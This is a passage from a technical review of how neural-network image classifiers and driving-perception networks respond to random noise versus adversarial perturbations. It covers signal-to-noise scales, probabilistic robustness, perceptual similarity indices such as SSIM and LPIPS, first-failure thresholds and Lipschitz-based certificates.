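When a perturbation of a d-dimensional input is restricted to m random directions, m = 1 is the case of pure noise, and the length needed to cause an error is of the order of √d times the distance to the nearest error. The constants in the bounds on this length are loose for m = 1 but tight once m reaches a few hundred. An attacker who controls a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times as long as one who controls all of them. Noise that is mostly random can therefore still be dangerous if a small part of it is adversarial.

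The result holds for non-linear classifiers if the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes, is nearly flat. Fawzi and colleagues define its curvature κ as one divided by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side. They require κ times the distance to the boundary to be below about 0.2 · m/d. For m = 1 and a 1024 by 512 image, the ball's radius would have to be at least 7.9 million times the distance to the boundary. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary.

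In experiments with four image classifiers, the measured lengths were on average within 10% of √(d/m) · ‖r*‖₂. The smallest m tested was d/100, so the results support the formula for partly random perturbations but don't directly support it for pure noise.

Franceschi and colleagues compared how large purely random noise must be to change the label with a given probability with the size of the smallest attack that changes it, measured in the same norm. Their bounds require a weaker kind of flatness, in which the boundary fits between two parallel planes near the point closest to the input. They fitted one constant on a linear classifier of handwritten digits, then used it unchanged to predict how VGG-19, a deep network, would respond to several kinds of uniform noise on 200 photographs. The predictions were accurate for every kind they tested.

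Two details matter for anyone who wants to transfer this result to the common scale. Uniform noise between −ε and +ε has a root mean square of ε/√3, so it is 4.8 dB weaker than FGSM with the same limit. For Gaussian noise, the bounds also depend on the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how strongly the noise varies and how its values vary together. The factor between noise and the smallest attack is of the order of

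‖w‖₂ / ‖√Σ w‖₂

with the total noise power fixed at 1. This equals √d for independent noise of equal strength at every pixel, but it shrinks if the noise happens to vary most in the directions to which the classifier is sensitive. Two Gaussian noises with the same signal-to-noise ratio can therefore differ in harm even for a linear classifier.

### From noise errors to the nearest attack

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, turned the argument around: a network's error rate in noise predicts how close the nearest error is. In the linear case, an image with score s lies at a distance of s/‖w‖₂ from the boundary. Noise moves the score by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, so the error rate is μ = Φ(−s/(σ‖w‖₂)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for the distance gives

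distance = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each from 0 to 1. If a classifier errs on 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.233 away from the photograph, because Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. The noise has a typical length of 0.1 · √3072, or 5.54, which is 24 times that distance. In grey levels, the noise has ε = 25.5 and the nearest error has ε = 1.07, so the attack needs 27.5 dB less power than noise that causes an error only 1% of the time.

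Ford and colleagues compared this prediction with the nearest errors that PGD could find for several classifiers, and most images lay close to the predicted line. Individual images can deviate a lot from it. For one photograph of a panda, the formula predicted that the nearest error towards one particular wrong class would be at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. An attack free to choose any wrong class found an error at 0.024. Networks trained on attacked images deviated most, and their errors were further away than predicted. One such network, which classified handwritten digits, resisted small attacks but did no better in noise.

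A related theorem holds for any network. If a classifier errs on a share μ of noisy copies of an image (μ below one half), then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This limit is exact for linear classifiers, and no other boundary shape keeps the errors farther away. At σ = 0.1, keeping half the noisy copies at least 0.5 away from any error requires an error rate below about 3 in 10 million. The theorem applies to noisy images, so it does not prove that the clean image has an error nearby.

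Ford and colleagues use this link to test defences. Several published defences that only hid the gradient from attackers did not improve robustness to Gaussian noise, so a defence that helps against attacks but not noise may have the same flaw. The networks that Klingner and Fingscheidt trained with depth from Cityscapes video fit this pattern at ε = 8, though not in weaker noise, so it would be worth testing them with a stronger attack.

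### Measures between the average and the worst case

An average over noise hides rare failures, while an attack reports a failure that noise may never produce. Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case* (2021), connect the two with a norm of the loss ℓ over random perturbations δ:

( E[ ℓ(x + δ)^q ] )^(1/q)

This measure equals the average loss at q = 1 and approaches the maximum loss as q grows. If the loss is 0.1 for 99.9% of perturbations and 10 for the other 0.1%, the measure is 0.11 at q = 1, 5.0 at q = 10 and 9.3 at q = 100.

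Plain random sampling fails at large q because it rarely draws the perturbations that dominate the result. Rice and colleagues instead make perturbations with higher loss more likely to be drawn, strengthen this preference step by step, and take the geometric mean of the losses. The table shows their estimates for three classifiers of small photographs, with perturbations of up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

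| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| PGD attacks | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The network trained on noise has the lowest loss up to q = 10, and the one trained on attacks has the lowest from q = 100. Even q = 1,000 is far from the worst case for the first two networks, probably because of the number of dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, a box two thirds as wide as the allowed one in each dimension fills only 10^(−541) of its volume, so a region that an attacker can easily reach can have practically no weight in an average. Driving images have 500 times as many dimensions, so the same q would be even closer to the average case.

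Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, object that q has no clear meaning for a user. They instead use a tolerance ρ, and count an image as robust if the network is right on at least a fraction 1 − ρ of its randomly perturbed versions. They also trained a network to meet this goal by minimising the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of random perturbations. Their tests on the same small photographs used uniform noise and attacks of up to 8 grey levels.

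| Training | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy in noise | Images robust at ρ = 1% | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 94.4% | 91.3% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| PGD attacks | 84.4% | 84.2% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| Probabilistic | 93.8% | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

The measure separates the networks in a way that the average does not: training on clean images gives better results than training on attacks in the noise column but worse results in the next column. But a network that withstands 99% of random perturbations for most images can still fail under almost every attack. This is because, on the linear score, the most harmful 1% of noise draws start at 2.3 standard deviations and the most harmful billionth at 6.0, whereas FGSM reaches 1,001. For a simple problem with two Gaussian classes, Robey and colleagues prove that the accuracy lost to probabilistic robustness shrinks as 1/√d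 for any fixed tolerance above zero, but does not shrink for a tolerance of zero.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 229 trained classifiers in *PRBench* and concluded that training on attacks usually also gives the best protection against noise, while training on noise does little against attacks. Their measure includes only images that the network classifies correctly when clean, which raises the same problem as the mIoU ratio. For one network, at changes of up to 0.03 and ρ = 1%, the robust share is 98.0% after training on attacks, 94.9% after training on noise and 89.8% after ordinary training. Multiplying by clean accuracy gives 82.2%, 89.4% and 85.2% of all images, respectively, so training on attacks drops from first to last. In much stronger noise, of up to 0.12, it leads on both measures. Including images misclassified from the start, as the code of Robey and colleagues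 does, is reasonable for measuring how often the network is right, though Zhang and colleagues consider it a possible inconsistency.

These measures still depend on the chosen noise distribution. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, search a set of distributions for the most harmful one. They prove that the result lies between robustness to attacks and robustness to any single noise distribution in the set. This result depends on which distributions the set includes. If it includes every distribution, the search can put all the probability on the worst perturbation, and the measure becomes worst-case robustness.

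Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, derive a guarantee that a tester could compute from noise tests. Their bound on the probability of an error in noise simplifies to the average loss in noise divided by the smallest loss that any misclassified image can have. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a misclassified image has a loss of at least ln 2, or 0.69, because the network gives the correct class a probability of at most one half. An average loss of 0.05 thus guarantees an error rate in noise of at most 7.2%. The guarantee provides no protection against an attacker because it depends only on an average over noise.

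A tester could add curves between the noise curve and the attack curve by drawing many noise patterns per image at each ε and plotting the damage that only 1% or 0.1% of them exceed. To keep the signal-to-noise ratio equal, the noise would need the same root mean square as the attack, so uniform noise would have to extend to ±1.73ε. The mIoU of a whole image would probably vary little from draw to draw, because errors at so many pixels average out. Recording how often a particular pedestrian disappears from the output would be more informative. At 30 frames per second, a camera takes 108,000 frames an hour, each with new noise, so a failure with a probability of one in 100,000 per frame would occur about once an hour. Measuring such a rate by plain sampling takes millions of draws. With only 100 draws per object, a network that loses the pedestrian 2% of the time would have a 40% chance of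 passing a test that allows one failure.

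## Does equal power mean equal severity?

The signal-to-noise ratio weights all squared pixel changes equally, regardless of where they fall in the image or what pattern they form. This simplification is reasonable for noise and gradient attacks, which alter pixels across the image, but less so for changes in lighting, a sticker on a sign or a camera that has slipped in its mount.

### Brightness, stickers and shifts

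Adding 20 to every pixel value gives ε = 20, or 14 dB for an image with X = 100. The brighter image looks like the same street in stronger sunlight, yet Gaussian noise with less power (ε = 16) left the joint network from 2020 with 28% of its clean mIoU. The shift changes a linear score by 20 times the sum of its weights. It has no effect if the score depends only on differences between neighbouring pixels, because the weights then sum to zero, but it changes the score as much as the best attack of the same power if all the weights are equal.

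Real networks seem to be closer to the harmless case. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Panoptic Segmentation for Automated Driving*, applied 19 kinds of degradation to the 500 Cityscapes validation images. Panoptic segmentation gives every pixel a class and also separates individual objects, such as one parked car from the next. Its score, panoptic quality (PQ), counts a predicted object as correct if its IoU with a true one is above 0.5:

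PQ = (sum of the IoUs of correct objects) / (TP + FP/2 + FN/2)

Their strong light and Gaussian noise come from the ImageNet-C family of corruptions, whose power Becker and colleagues measured on everyday photographs. The table combines the two sources and lists the PQ of a version of the OneFormer network that scores 68.5 on clean images.

| ImageNet-C level | Peak SNR, brightness | Peak SNR, noise | PQ, brightness | PQ, noise |
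|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.7 dB | 22.3 dB | 67.0 | 48.4 |
| 3 | 12.9 dB | 15.8 dB | 66.4 | 32.4 |
| 5 | 9.4 dB | 10.6 dB | 63.9 | 11.5 |

The brightness change has more power than the noise at every level, but at level 5 the network keeps 93% of its clean PQ under the brightness change and 17% under the noise. The ratios would differ somewhat on Cityscapes images, but hardly enough to close this gap.

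A sticker raises a different problem. If it covers 1% of the image and changes the pixels there by a root mean square of 100, then

ε = √(0.01 · 100²) = 10

In an image of 1024 by 512 pixels, this is a square with sides of 72 pixels, large enough to hide a pedestrian some distance away. The sticker could also sit harmlessly in the sky with the same ε. Scattering the changed pixels at random would produce something like salt-and-pepper noise, again with the same ε. A tester can recover some of the lost information by computing ε separately inside the outline of each object. A pedestrian behind the sticker then has a local ε of 100, while objects the sticker doesn't touch have a local ε of zero.

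The third case is a shift of the whole image by a few pixels. If s is the standard deviation of the pixel values and ρ the correlation between pixels that far apart, the strength is

ε = s · √( 2 · (1 − ρ) )

With s = 60 and ρ = 0.95 (an invented but plausible value), ε is 19, almost as much as for the brightness change. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes this objection to all the usual norms: people barely notice a slight shift or rotation that produces a large distance, while removing a few important edges can change what they see even though the distance is small. Shifts also complicate scoring, because a network that correctly finds every object in its new position loses points unless the tester moves the labels too. Becker and colleagues warn of this problem with elastic distortion, which bends the image but leaves the labels where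 they were.

The root mean square also ignores spatial frequency, or how finely a perturbation varies across the image. Averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels reduces independent noise from σ = 8 to σ = 2 but barely weakens smooth blotches much wider than a block. A network that condenses the image in a similar way could therefore remove most of the fine noise and keep the blotches. The root mean square doesn't measure visibility either, since the same grain that stands out against a clear sky can disappear in foliage.

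### Scales based on image similarity

The structural similarity index (SSIM) was designed to follow human judgement more closely. For two matching patches x and y, with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_xy, it is

SSIM = [ (2μ_xμ_y + C₁) / (μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁) ] · [ (2σ_xy + C₂) / (σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂) ]

The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and structure. The small constants C₁ and C₂, usually 6.5 and 58.5 for values up to 255, prevent division by zero. An image's score is the average over its patches. According to *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026), SSIM can fall when object boundaries blur or edges smear, even if the pixel error is moderate. A multi-scale version repeats the comparison on smaller and smaller copies of the image to capture coarse structure as well as detail.

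The next table applies the formula to two perturbations with ε = 20, for patches with a mean of 100.

| Patch | Standard deviation | SSIM, brightness +20 | SSIM, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, such as sky | 5 | 0.98 | 0.21 |
| Moderate texture | 20 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| Strong contrast | 60 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

SSIM therefore handles the brightness example well, and it also reflects how texture hides noise. It does no better with the sticker, which changes only about 1% of the patches, so the average stays near 0.99 whether the sticker covers a pedestrian or a cloud. SSIM is also sensitive to misalignment, so a small shift can still register as a large change.

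Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares the two images inside a neural network trained to classify photographs. As *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) explains, the software first scales the network's internal outputs to length one at each position. It then weights their differences, using weights fitted to human judgements of similarity:

LPIPS = Σ over layers l of the average over positions of ‖ w_l ⊙ ( ĝ_l(x) − ĝ_l(x′) ) ‖²

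Here ĝ_l is the scaled output of layer l, w_l are the weights, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. A larger LPIPS means a greater difference.

The two indices can give completely different results. In the measurements by Becker and colleagues, the following corruptions have nearly the same power, with ε at about 57 grey levels.

| Corruption and level | Peak SNR | 1 − SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
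| Gaussian noise, 4 | 13.1 dB | 0.042 | 0.595 |
| Fog, 2 | 12.9 dB | 0.179 | 0.255 |
| Loss of contrast, 5 | 12.9 dB | 0.176 | 0.598 |
| Elastic distortion, 2 | 12.8 dB | 0.137 | 0.511 |

Fog is the largest change of the four by SSIM but the smallest by LPIPS, while noise is the smallest by SSIM and practically tied for the largest by LPIPS. Measuring similarity instead of power therefore does not establish which corruption is more severe, because the ranking depends on the similarity index the tester chooses.

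SSIM values are also hard to compare between papers. Becker and colleagues report an SSIM of 0.98 for Gaussian noise with a peak SNR of 19 dB, or an ε of about 29. The benchmark *RobustSpring* reports 0.20 for noise of almost exactly the same strength. Smoother images could explain part of the difference, but with the usual constants the SSIM formula gives only about 0.90 for this noise, even in patches with a standard deviation of 60. The two papers probably computed SSIM with different software settings, which is less of a risk with the root mean square because it has far fewer settings.

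### Equal similarity in RobustSpring

*RobustSpring* sets the severity of its corruptions by image similarity, with a target SSIM of 0.7 in general and 0.2 for noise. It applies 20 corruptions to a rendered stereo video. One of its tasks is to estimate optical flow, which is how far each point in the image moves between two frames. Each corruption has only one severity level, because testing a single network on all 20 can already produce 2.1 terabytes of data.

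In the user study behind these targets, participants saw a clean frame next to three versions with the same corruption, at SSIMs of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.2, and chose the one that looked reasonably corrupted. Their 87% agreement with the benchmark is well above the 33% expected from guessing. However, each page showed only one type of corruption, so nobody compared noise with fog directly. The study therefore supports the claim that each setting is moderate for its type, but doesn't show that all the types are equally strong.

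The benchmark's measure of robustness starts from the change in a network's output f relative to the change in the image I:

L = ‖ f(I) − f(I_c) ‖ / ‖ I − I_c ‖

I_c is the corrupted image. *RobustSpring* then drops the denominator, on the grounds that the SSIM settings make all the corrupted images deviate by a similar amount. But the denominator measures pixel differences, which are far from equal. The brightness change adds 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 99 grey levels, whereas the Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.115, or 29 grey levels. Clipping reduces the brightness difference, but would make it as small as the noise only if the image were nearly white.

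Dividing by the unclipped strengths changes how noise and brightness compare. For the network SPyNet, the predicted motion changes by an average of 2.72 pixels under the brightness change and 2.22 pixels under Gaussian noise, so brightness appears slightly more harmful. After the division, noise is 2.8 times as harmful per grey level. For the network RAFT, the average changes are 0.92 pixels under the brightness change and 7.43 pixels under noise, so noise is about 8 times as harmful before the division and 27 times after it.

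SSIM and power give similar settings for comparing Gaussian noise with impulse noise. *RobustSpring* sets both to an SSIM of 0.20, altering 7.5% of the pixels for impulse noise, its version of salt-and-pepper noise. The impulse noise then has an ε of at least 35, compared with 29 for the Gaussian noise. The difference is 1.5 dB in a mid-grey image and about 3 dB in the earlier example with a standard deviation of 60.

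### Measuring robustness against human vision

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, put corruptions on a scale from 0, for no visible damage, to 1, for the loss of all visual information. They define visual change as

Δ_v = max( 0, 1 − VIF )

VIF, or visual information fidelity, estimates how much of the information that a person could extract from the original image remains in the corrupted one. The software splits both images into wavelets, patterns of different sizes and orientations. In simplified form,

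VIF = Σ log( 1 + g²s² / (σ_v² + σ_n²) ) / Σ log( 1 + s² / σ_n² )

where s² is the local variance of the original, g the factor by which the corruption weakens it, σ_v² the variance of any added noise, and σ_n² a fixed amount of noise that stands for the limits of human vision. A uniform brightness change without clipping leaves g at 1 and adds no noise, so Δ_v is zero. For Gaussian noise with σ = 20 in a patch with s = 20, taking σ_n² = 2 gives a VIF of 0.13 and a Δ_v of 0.87. The formula cannot handle shifts and rotations, and Shen and colleagues exclude geometric changes from their scale.

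Their measure of robustness is a network's accuracy averaged evenly over the whole range of visual change:

R = average over v from 0 to 1 of P( correct answer | Δ_v = v )

R is the area under a curve of accuracy against Δ_v. The curve is estimated by corrupting images at random settings, sorting them into 40 bins by Δ_v, calculating the accuracy in each bin, and fitting a smooth curve that never rises as Δ_v increases. Random settings avoid the gaps that preset levels can leave. ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, for example, covers only 44% of the Δ_v range and has almost no images below 0.5. Two classifiers that were nearly tied on ImageNet-C had different values of R, and another pair ranked in the opposite order.

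Shen and colleagues also measured human accuracy, using 7,718 online participants and 14 corruptions. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a choice among 16 categories. With A_h and A_m as the areas under the human and the network's curves, they define two indices:

HMRI = 1 − (area by which people lead) / A_h

MRSI = (area by which the network leads) / A_m

As an example, take an A_h of 0.80, with people leading in accuracy by a total of 0.10 over part of the range and the network leading by 0.02 elsewhere. A_m is then 0.72, HMRI is 0.875 and MRSI is 0.028. HMRI and MRSI measure the two leads separately because a network's advantage in heavy noise would otherwise hide its failures in light noise. None of the 21 networks matched human accuracy across the whole range of Gaussian noise, although the best three were more accurate than people when Δ_v exceeded 0.85.

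They found that people's accuracy curves for Gaussian, uniform, shot and impulse noise were statistically indistinguishable. Networks also did about equally well under Gaussian and uniform noise up to a Δ_v of 0.8, but beyond that they did better under uniform noise. Two perturbations that are equally severe for people can therefore differ in severity for a network, which counts against using human vision to equate corruptions for machines. The result is also a problem for the SNR, because VIF depends on added noise only through its variance, so equal Δ_v for Gaussian and uniform noise means roughly equal power.

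### How well similarity predicts damage

Wang and colleagues calculated how closely eight image quality indices follow panoptic quality. The table gives the linear correlations for two of their networks. A negative sign means only that the index rises as panoptic quality falls.

| Index | What it compares | EfficientPS | OneFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak SNR | Squared pixel differences | 0.807 | 0.813 |
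| SSIM | Local brightness, contrast and structure | 0.948 | 0.961 |
| CW-SSIM | Structure in wavelets | 0.954 | 0.975 |
| FSIM | Edges and other features | 0.921 | 0.966 |
| LPIPS | Features inside a network | −0.948 | −0.979 |
| FID | Distributions of network features | −0.923 | −0.947 |
| NIQE | Deviation from typical natural images | −0.513 | −0.569 |
| BRISQUE | Learned quality score, without the original | −0.519 | −0.661 |

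Peak SNR has the weakest correlation of the six indices that use the clean images. Wang and colleagues conclude that peak SNR cannot predict the loss of performance, and cite strong light as an example. Strong light at its two higher levels had the lowest peak SNR of all the degradations, yet segmentation remained among the best.

The high values for the other indices are averages of correlations calculated separately for each type of degradation, and most types have only three levels of severity. With so few levels, any index that worsens steadily from light to heavy snow will correlate strongly with PQ if PQ also worsens steadily. (The study's rank correlations are all multiples of 1/30, as an average over 15 types with three levels each would be.) A correlation of 0.98 therefore means that LPIPS tracks the severity of snow, or of blur, but not that snow and blur with the same LPIPS do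 equal damage.

*Data Quality Matters* (Steinhauser, Reis and colleagues, 2025) altered 2,126 KITTI images with two kinds of compression and also used simulated copies of the same scenes. It compared a segmentation network's output on each altered image with its output on the original. With the different types of change pooled, mIoU had a correlation of 0.59 with peak SNR, 0.62 with SSIM and −0.87 with LPIPS, so a straight-line fit accounts for 35%, 38% and 76% of the variation, respectively. SSIM was hardly better than peak SNR, which is based on the power of the change, while LPIPS was much better than both. The study included no noise or attacks, so it doesn't show whether LPIPS would put those on a common scale.

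### Attacks limited by perception

Attackers can also limit the perceptual change to an image instead of the norm of the perturbation. Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, set the limit with the structural similarity index (SSIM) and defeated classifiers that had been among the best at resisting norm-limited attacks.

Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, used people instead of a formula to judge how closely altered images resemble the original. Their program generates a set of altered images and hides those that the network still classifies correctly. A person picks the remaining images that look most like the original, and the program generates the next set from those choices. The method needs only the network's outputs, not its gradient.

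They tried a version of this attack on handwritten-digit classifiers trained to withstand any change of up to ε per pixel, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Limit used in training | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with the same limit | 0% | 0% | 10% | 23.3% | 36.7% |
| Attack judged by human perception | 46.7% | 46.7% | 73.3% | 76.7% | 83.3% |

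Salamati and colleagues conclude that measuring robustness by such norms alone is not enough. However, the comparison is uneven because the second attack did not have to stay within the training limit of 0.02, or 5 grey levels. It counted as successful if people could still read the digit, which allows far larger changes, so the networks failed under changes they were never trained to withstand. The result is a good reason to test other kinds of change, but it does not show that the training failed within its own limit, or that the second attack would do more damage at equal power.

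Their test of whether people agree with each other also gives the norms some support. Twenty volunteers each picked the five images closest to an original from a set of up to 20. A volunteer differed from the group by 0.73 choices on average, and a ranking by the L1 norm differed by 1.18, so the norm was not much worse than a typical volunteer at matching the group's choices.

A smooth change in colour, like the one in the brightness example, can be mild on average and still fool a network when an attacker chooses it. In the same study, Salamati and colleagues darkened the red, green and blue channels of traffic-sign images by different amounts and found a misclassified version of every sign they tried.

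### The case for power

The SNR needs only one pass over the pixels and no model of human vision. Perceptual indices depend on such a model, and an attacker can exploit its errors. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) found that changes invisible to people can often reverse which of two images an index rates as closer to a third. An attack limited by LPIPS could therefore produce an image that scores as similar to the original without looking similar. The root mean square has no learned parts that an attacker could exploit in this way.

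Power also has a physical meaning for a camera, because engineers can calculate SNR from the number of photons, which they can't do for SSIM. If a pixel collects an average of N photons, the count has a variance of N, so the SNR from this source alone is N²/N = N. A pixel with 10,000 photons has an SNR of 40 dB, and one with 100 photons has 20 dB. Engineers can therefore relate a noise test to exposure time and the amount of light, although the camera's later processing changes the relationship.

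Independent additive noises with ε = 6 and ε = 8 combine to exactly √(6² + 8²) = 10 before clipping, whatever the image contains. An engineer can use this rule to divide a noise budget between the sensor and the electronics. SSIM has no such rule because its value depends on the texture of every patch.

The comparison by Klingner and colleagues also did not include changes like the brightness, sticker and shift examples. Their four perturbations change individual pixels across the whole image and leave objects where they are. In that setting, unequal damage at equal ε is a finding about the network, and a tester needs a measure of strength that is independent of the network to make it. But the examples show that equal SNR could not be read as equal severity if the scale were extended to weather, lighting or camera movement.

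### Is visibility to people the right standard?

Human vision is a sensible reference for what a car should handle. If people can easily recognise a pedestrian in light fog, the network should too. How visible an attack is also matters when someone might notice and remove it, such as a sticker on a road sign. It matters less for a perturbation inserted between the camera and the network, because nobody normally watches those images.

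Human vision is less suitable as a predictor of damage. In *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset with several densities of fog, one fog-removal method produced images with a lower SSIM than the foggy originals, yet it was the best or joint best for vehicle detection at every density. *FogDrive* attributes this to the detector's reliance on coarse outlines, contrast and sharp edges, which SSIM and peak SNR do not capture well.

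LPIPS did better in the KITTI study, but this may have little to do with human vision. It compares features inside a neural network, so it may predict damage to another network partly because the two process images in similar ways. If so, a scale for machine cameras should be based less on human judgement and more on the network under test. The drawback is that every network would need its own scale, whereas ε = 8 is the same perturbation strength for all of them.

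## Can strength be measured by the damage it does?

Klingner and colleagues fix the strength of a perturbation and measure the damage. A tester can also fix the damage and ask how strong each perturbation has to be to cause it. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, put both questions in one framework. They start from a network f, an image x with correct labels y, and a performance score h, such as the share of pixels that the network labels correctly. The worst-case performance under a budget ε is

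h_ε(x, y) = min over all r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε of h( f(x + r), y )

The generalised robustness radius reverses this. It is the smallest budget with which an attacker can push the score down to a chosen level γ:

R(x, y) = smallest ε for which some r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε gives h( f(x + r), y ) ≤ γ

The level γ can also depend on the clean score. Setting it to half the clean mIoU, for example, corresponds to Q = 50%.

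### From a curve to a threshold

The interpolation that matched noise with FGSM can also estimate ε₅₀, the strength at which Q falls to 50%. Klingner and colleagues published the results needed to do this for the joint network, the one with depth training. Under Gaussian noise, Q is 61.4% at ε = 8 and 28.0% at ε = 16, so ε₅₀ is 8 · 2^(11.4/33.4), or 10.1. Under FGSM, Q is 52.2% at ε = 4 and 31.9% at ε = 8, so ε₅₀ is 4 · 2^(2.2/20.3), or 4.3. The attack therefore needs 7.4 dB less power than noise to halve the mIoU.

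Other thresholds give very different gaps:

| Remaining Q | Gaussian noise | FGSM | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.3 | Below 0.25 | More than 22 dB |
| 70% | 6.4 | 0.38 | 24.4 dB |
| 50% | 10.1 | 4.3 | 7.4 dB |
| 30% | 15.3 | 8.6 | 5.0 dB |

A single threshold captures one point of the curve and discards its shape. That FGSM halves the mIoU at ε = 4.3, for example, doesn't reveal that the network has already lost more than a quarter of it at ε = 0.25. Where the FGSM curve is flat, the measured strength is also sensitive to the choice of threshold. Moving the threshold from 64% to 60% more than doubles the FGSM strength, from 0.92 to 1.96, but raises the noise strength only from 7.5 to 8.2.

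Some curves never reach the threshold. Under the Metzen attack on Cityscapes, SegFormer's Q never fell below 70.1%, so its ε₅₀ is known only to be above 16. Anyone averaging thresholds over several perturbations has to decide what number to use in such cases.

### The smallest attack on each image

A tester can also look for a separate threshold on each image. In *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving*, Cheng (2019) recorded the smallest ε at which FGSM succeeded on each image. The networks estimated a quantity the car needs for steering, in this case the position of the centre of its own lane, and an attack succeeded if it moved the estimate by 80 pixels. By comparison, when people marked the lane centre twice on the same image, 1,280 pixels wide, their two marks were often 10 pixels apart.

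The study compared six networks before and after extra training meant to keep the estimate within a set tolerance when features in a late layer changed slightly. Average performance stayed about the same. The smallest successful ε also hardly changed in some networks, such as the second, but in others, attacks on a large share of the images had to be stronger to succeed after the training. The comparison started from images that both versions had predicted perfectly, so differences in clean performance did not affect it.

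Cheng treated two thresholds as roughly equal if they differed by less than 0.05. The pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so if ε used the same scale, 0.05 corresponds to 6.4 grey levels. This is more than FGSM needed to halve the joint network's mIoU, so thresholds counted as roughly equal could differ substantially. FGSM may also miss smaller perturbations that would have succeeded, so each recorded value is an upper limit on the true minimum.

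If a perturbation that makes the network fail on an image also does so at every higher strength, the share of images with a threshold at or below ε is the attack's success rate at ε. The full list of thresholds then gives the success rate at every strength, but their average does not. For segmentation, a tester would first have to define failure on a single image, perhaps as the disappearance of a pedestrian from the output. Noise also requires a rule for combining draws, since each can give a different threshold. One option is to record the σ at which half of the draws cause a failure.

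### First failure in bad weather

Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, use the intensity at first failure as their measure. Software adds an effect such as fog to a clean image x at an intensity i between 0 and 1, which gives φ(x, i). The first failure coefficient (FFC) and its average over the test images T (AFFC) are

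FFC(x) = smallest i for which the outputs on x and φ(x, i) differ

AFFC = (1/|T|) · Σ FFC(x)

Two outputs count as the same if the object's class matches and the boxes overlap enough. Pettersen and Zhu tested four detectors on 100 images with seven effects, raising each effect's intensity in steps of 2.5%. Averaged over all effects, the AFFC was 71.9% for Faster R-CNN, 43.5% for YOLOv11s, 43.0% for YOLOv5s and 39.6% for Detectron2.

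Scores are percentages of the software's maximum setting, which differs from effect to effect. YOLOv11s scored 90.5% for darkness, 61.1% for fog and 15.1% for snow, but snow is therefore not necessarily six times as dangerous as darkness. For snow, the confidence of all four detectors dropped sharply between 0 and 2.5% and then gradually recovered. Pettersen and Zhu attribute such abrupt changes to the software, and note that the settings would have to be matched to real measurements, such as visibility in fog or millimetres of rain per hour.

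Pettersen and Zhu tried the intensities in order because a binary search could miss the first failure if a detector fails at a low intensity and works again at a higher one. Their method takes up to 40 tests per image, while a binary search would need about six.

A detector counts as failing only when its output changes from its output on the clean image, so one that makes the same mistake on both the clean and the altered image has not failed. The tests also considered only the best-recognised object in each image, so a detector could stop detecting a distant pedestrian without affecting its score.

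Pettersen and Zhu suggest that relying on Faster R-CNN is dangerous above 70% fog, the average intensity at which it first fails. This limit is too high because, if the thresholds are spread evenly around the average, half of the images have already failed by then. The thresholds also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25.1 percentage points for Detectron2 in fog and more than 30 in two other cases. A safety limit should be based on the images that fail earliest, for example the intensity at which 1% have failed, although 100 images are too few to estimate that well.

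The measure is more useful for comparing versions of one detector under the same effect. In a second experiment, on traffic-cone detectors for a racing car, training with synthetic weather raised the overall AFFC from 83.9% to 89.6%. Further training brought no improvement. The score rose from 65% to 92.5% for sun flare but fell from 72.4% to at most 69.7% for snow.

### Guarantees against every attack

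An attack that succeeds gives an upper limit on the robustness radius. A certificate gives a lower limit, a budget within which no perturbation can do the chosen damage, whatever method the attacker uses. Massena and colleagues obtain certificates by building networks whose output can change only by a limited amount:

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ L · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

The constant L is called the Lipschitz constant, and both norms are L2 norms. Suppose the highest class score at a pixel exceeds the second highest by a margin m. The smallest change that makes them equal lowers one by m/2 and raises the other by m/2, which has an L2 norm of m/√2. The input must therefore change by at least

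R_pixel = m / (√2 · L)

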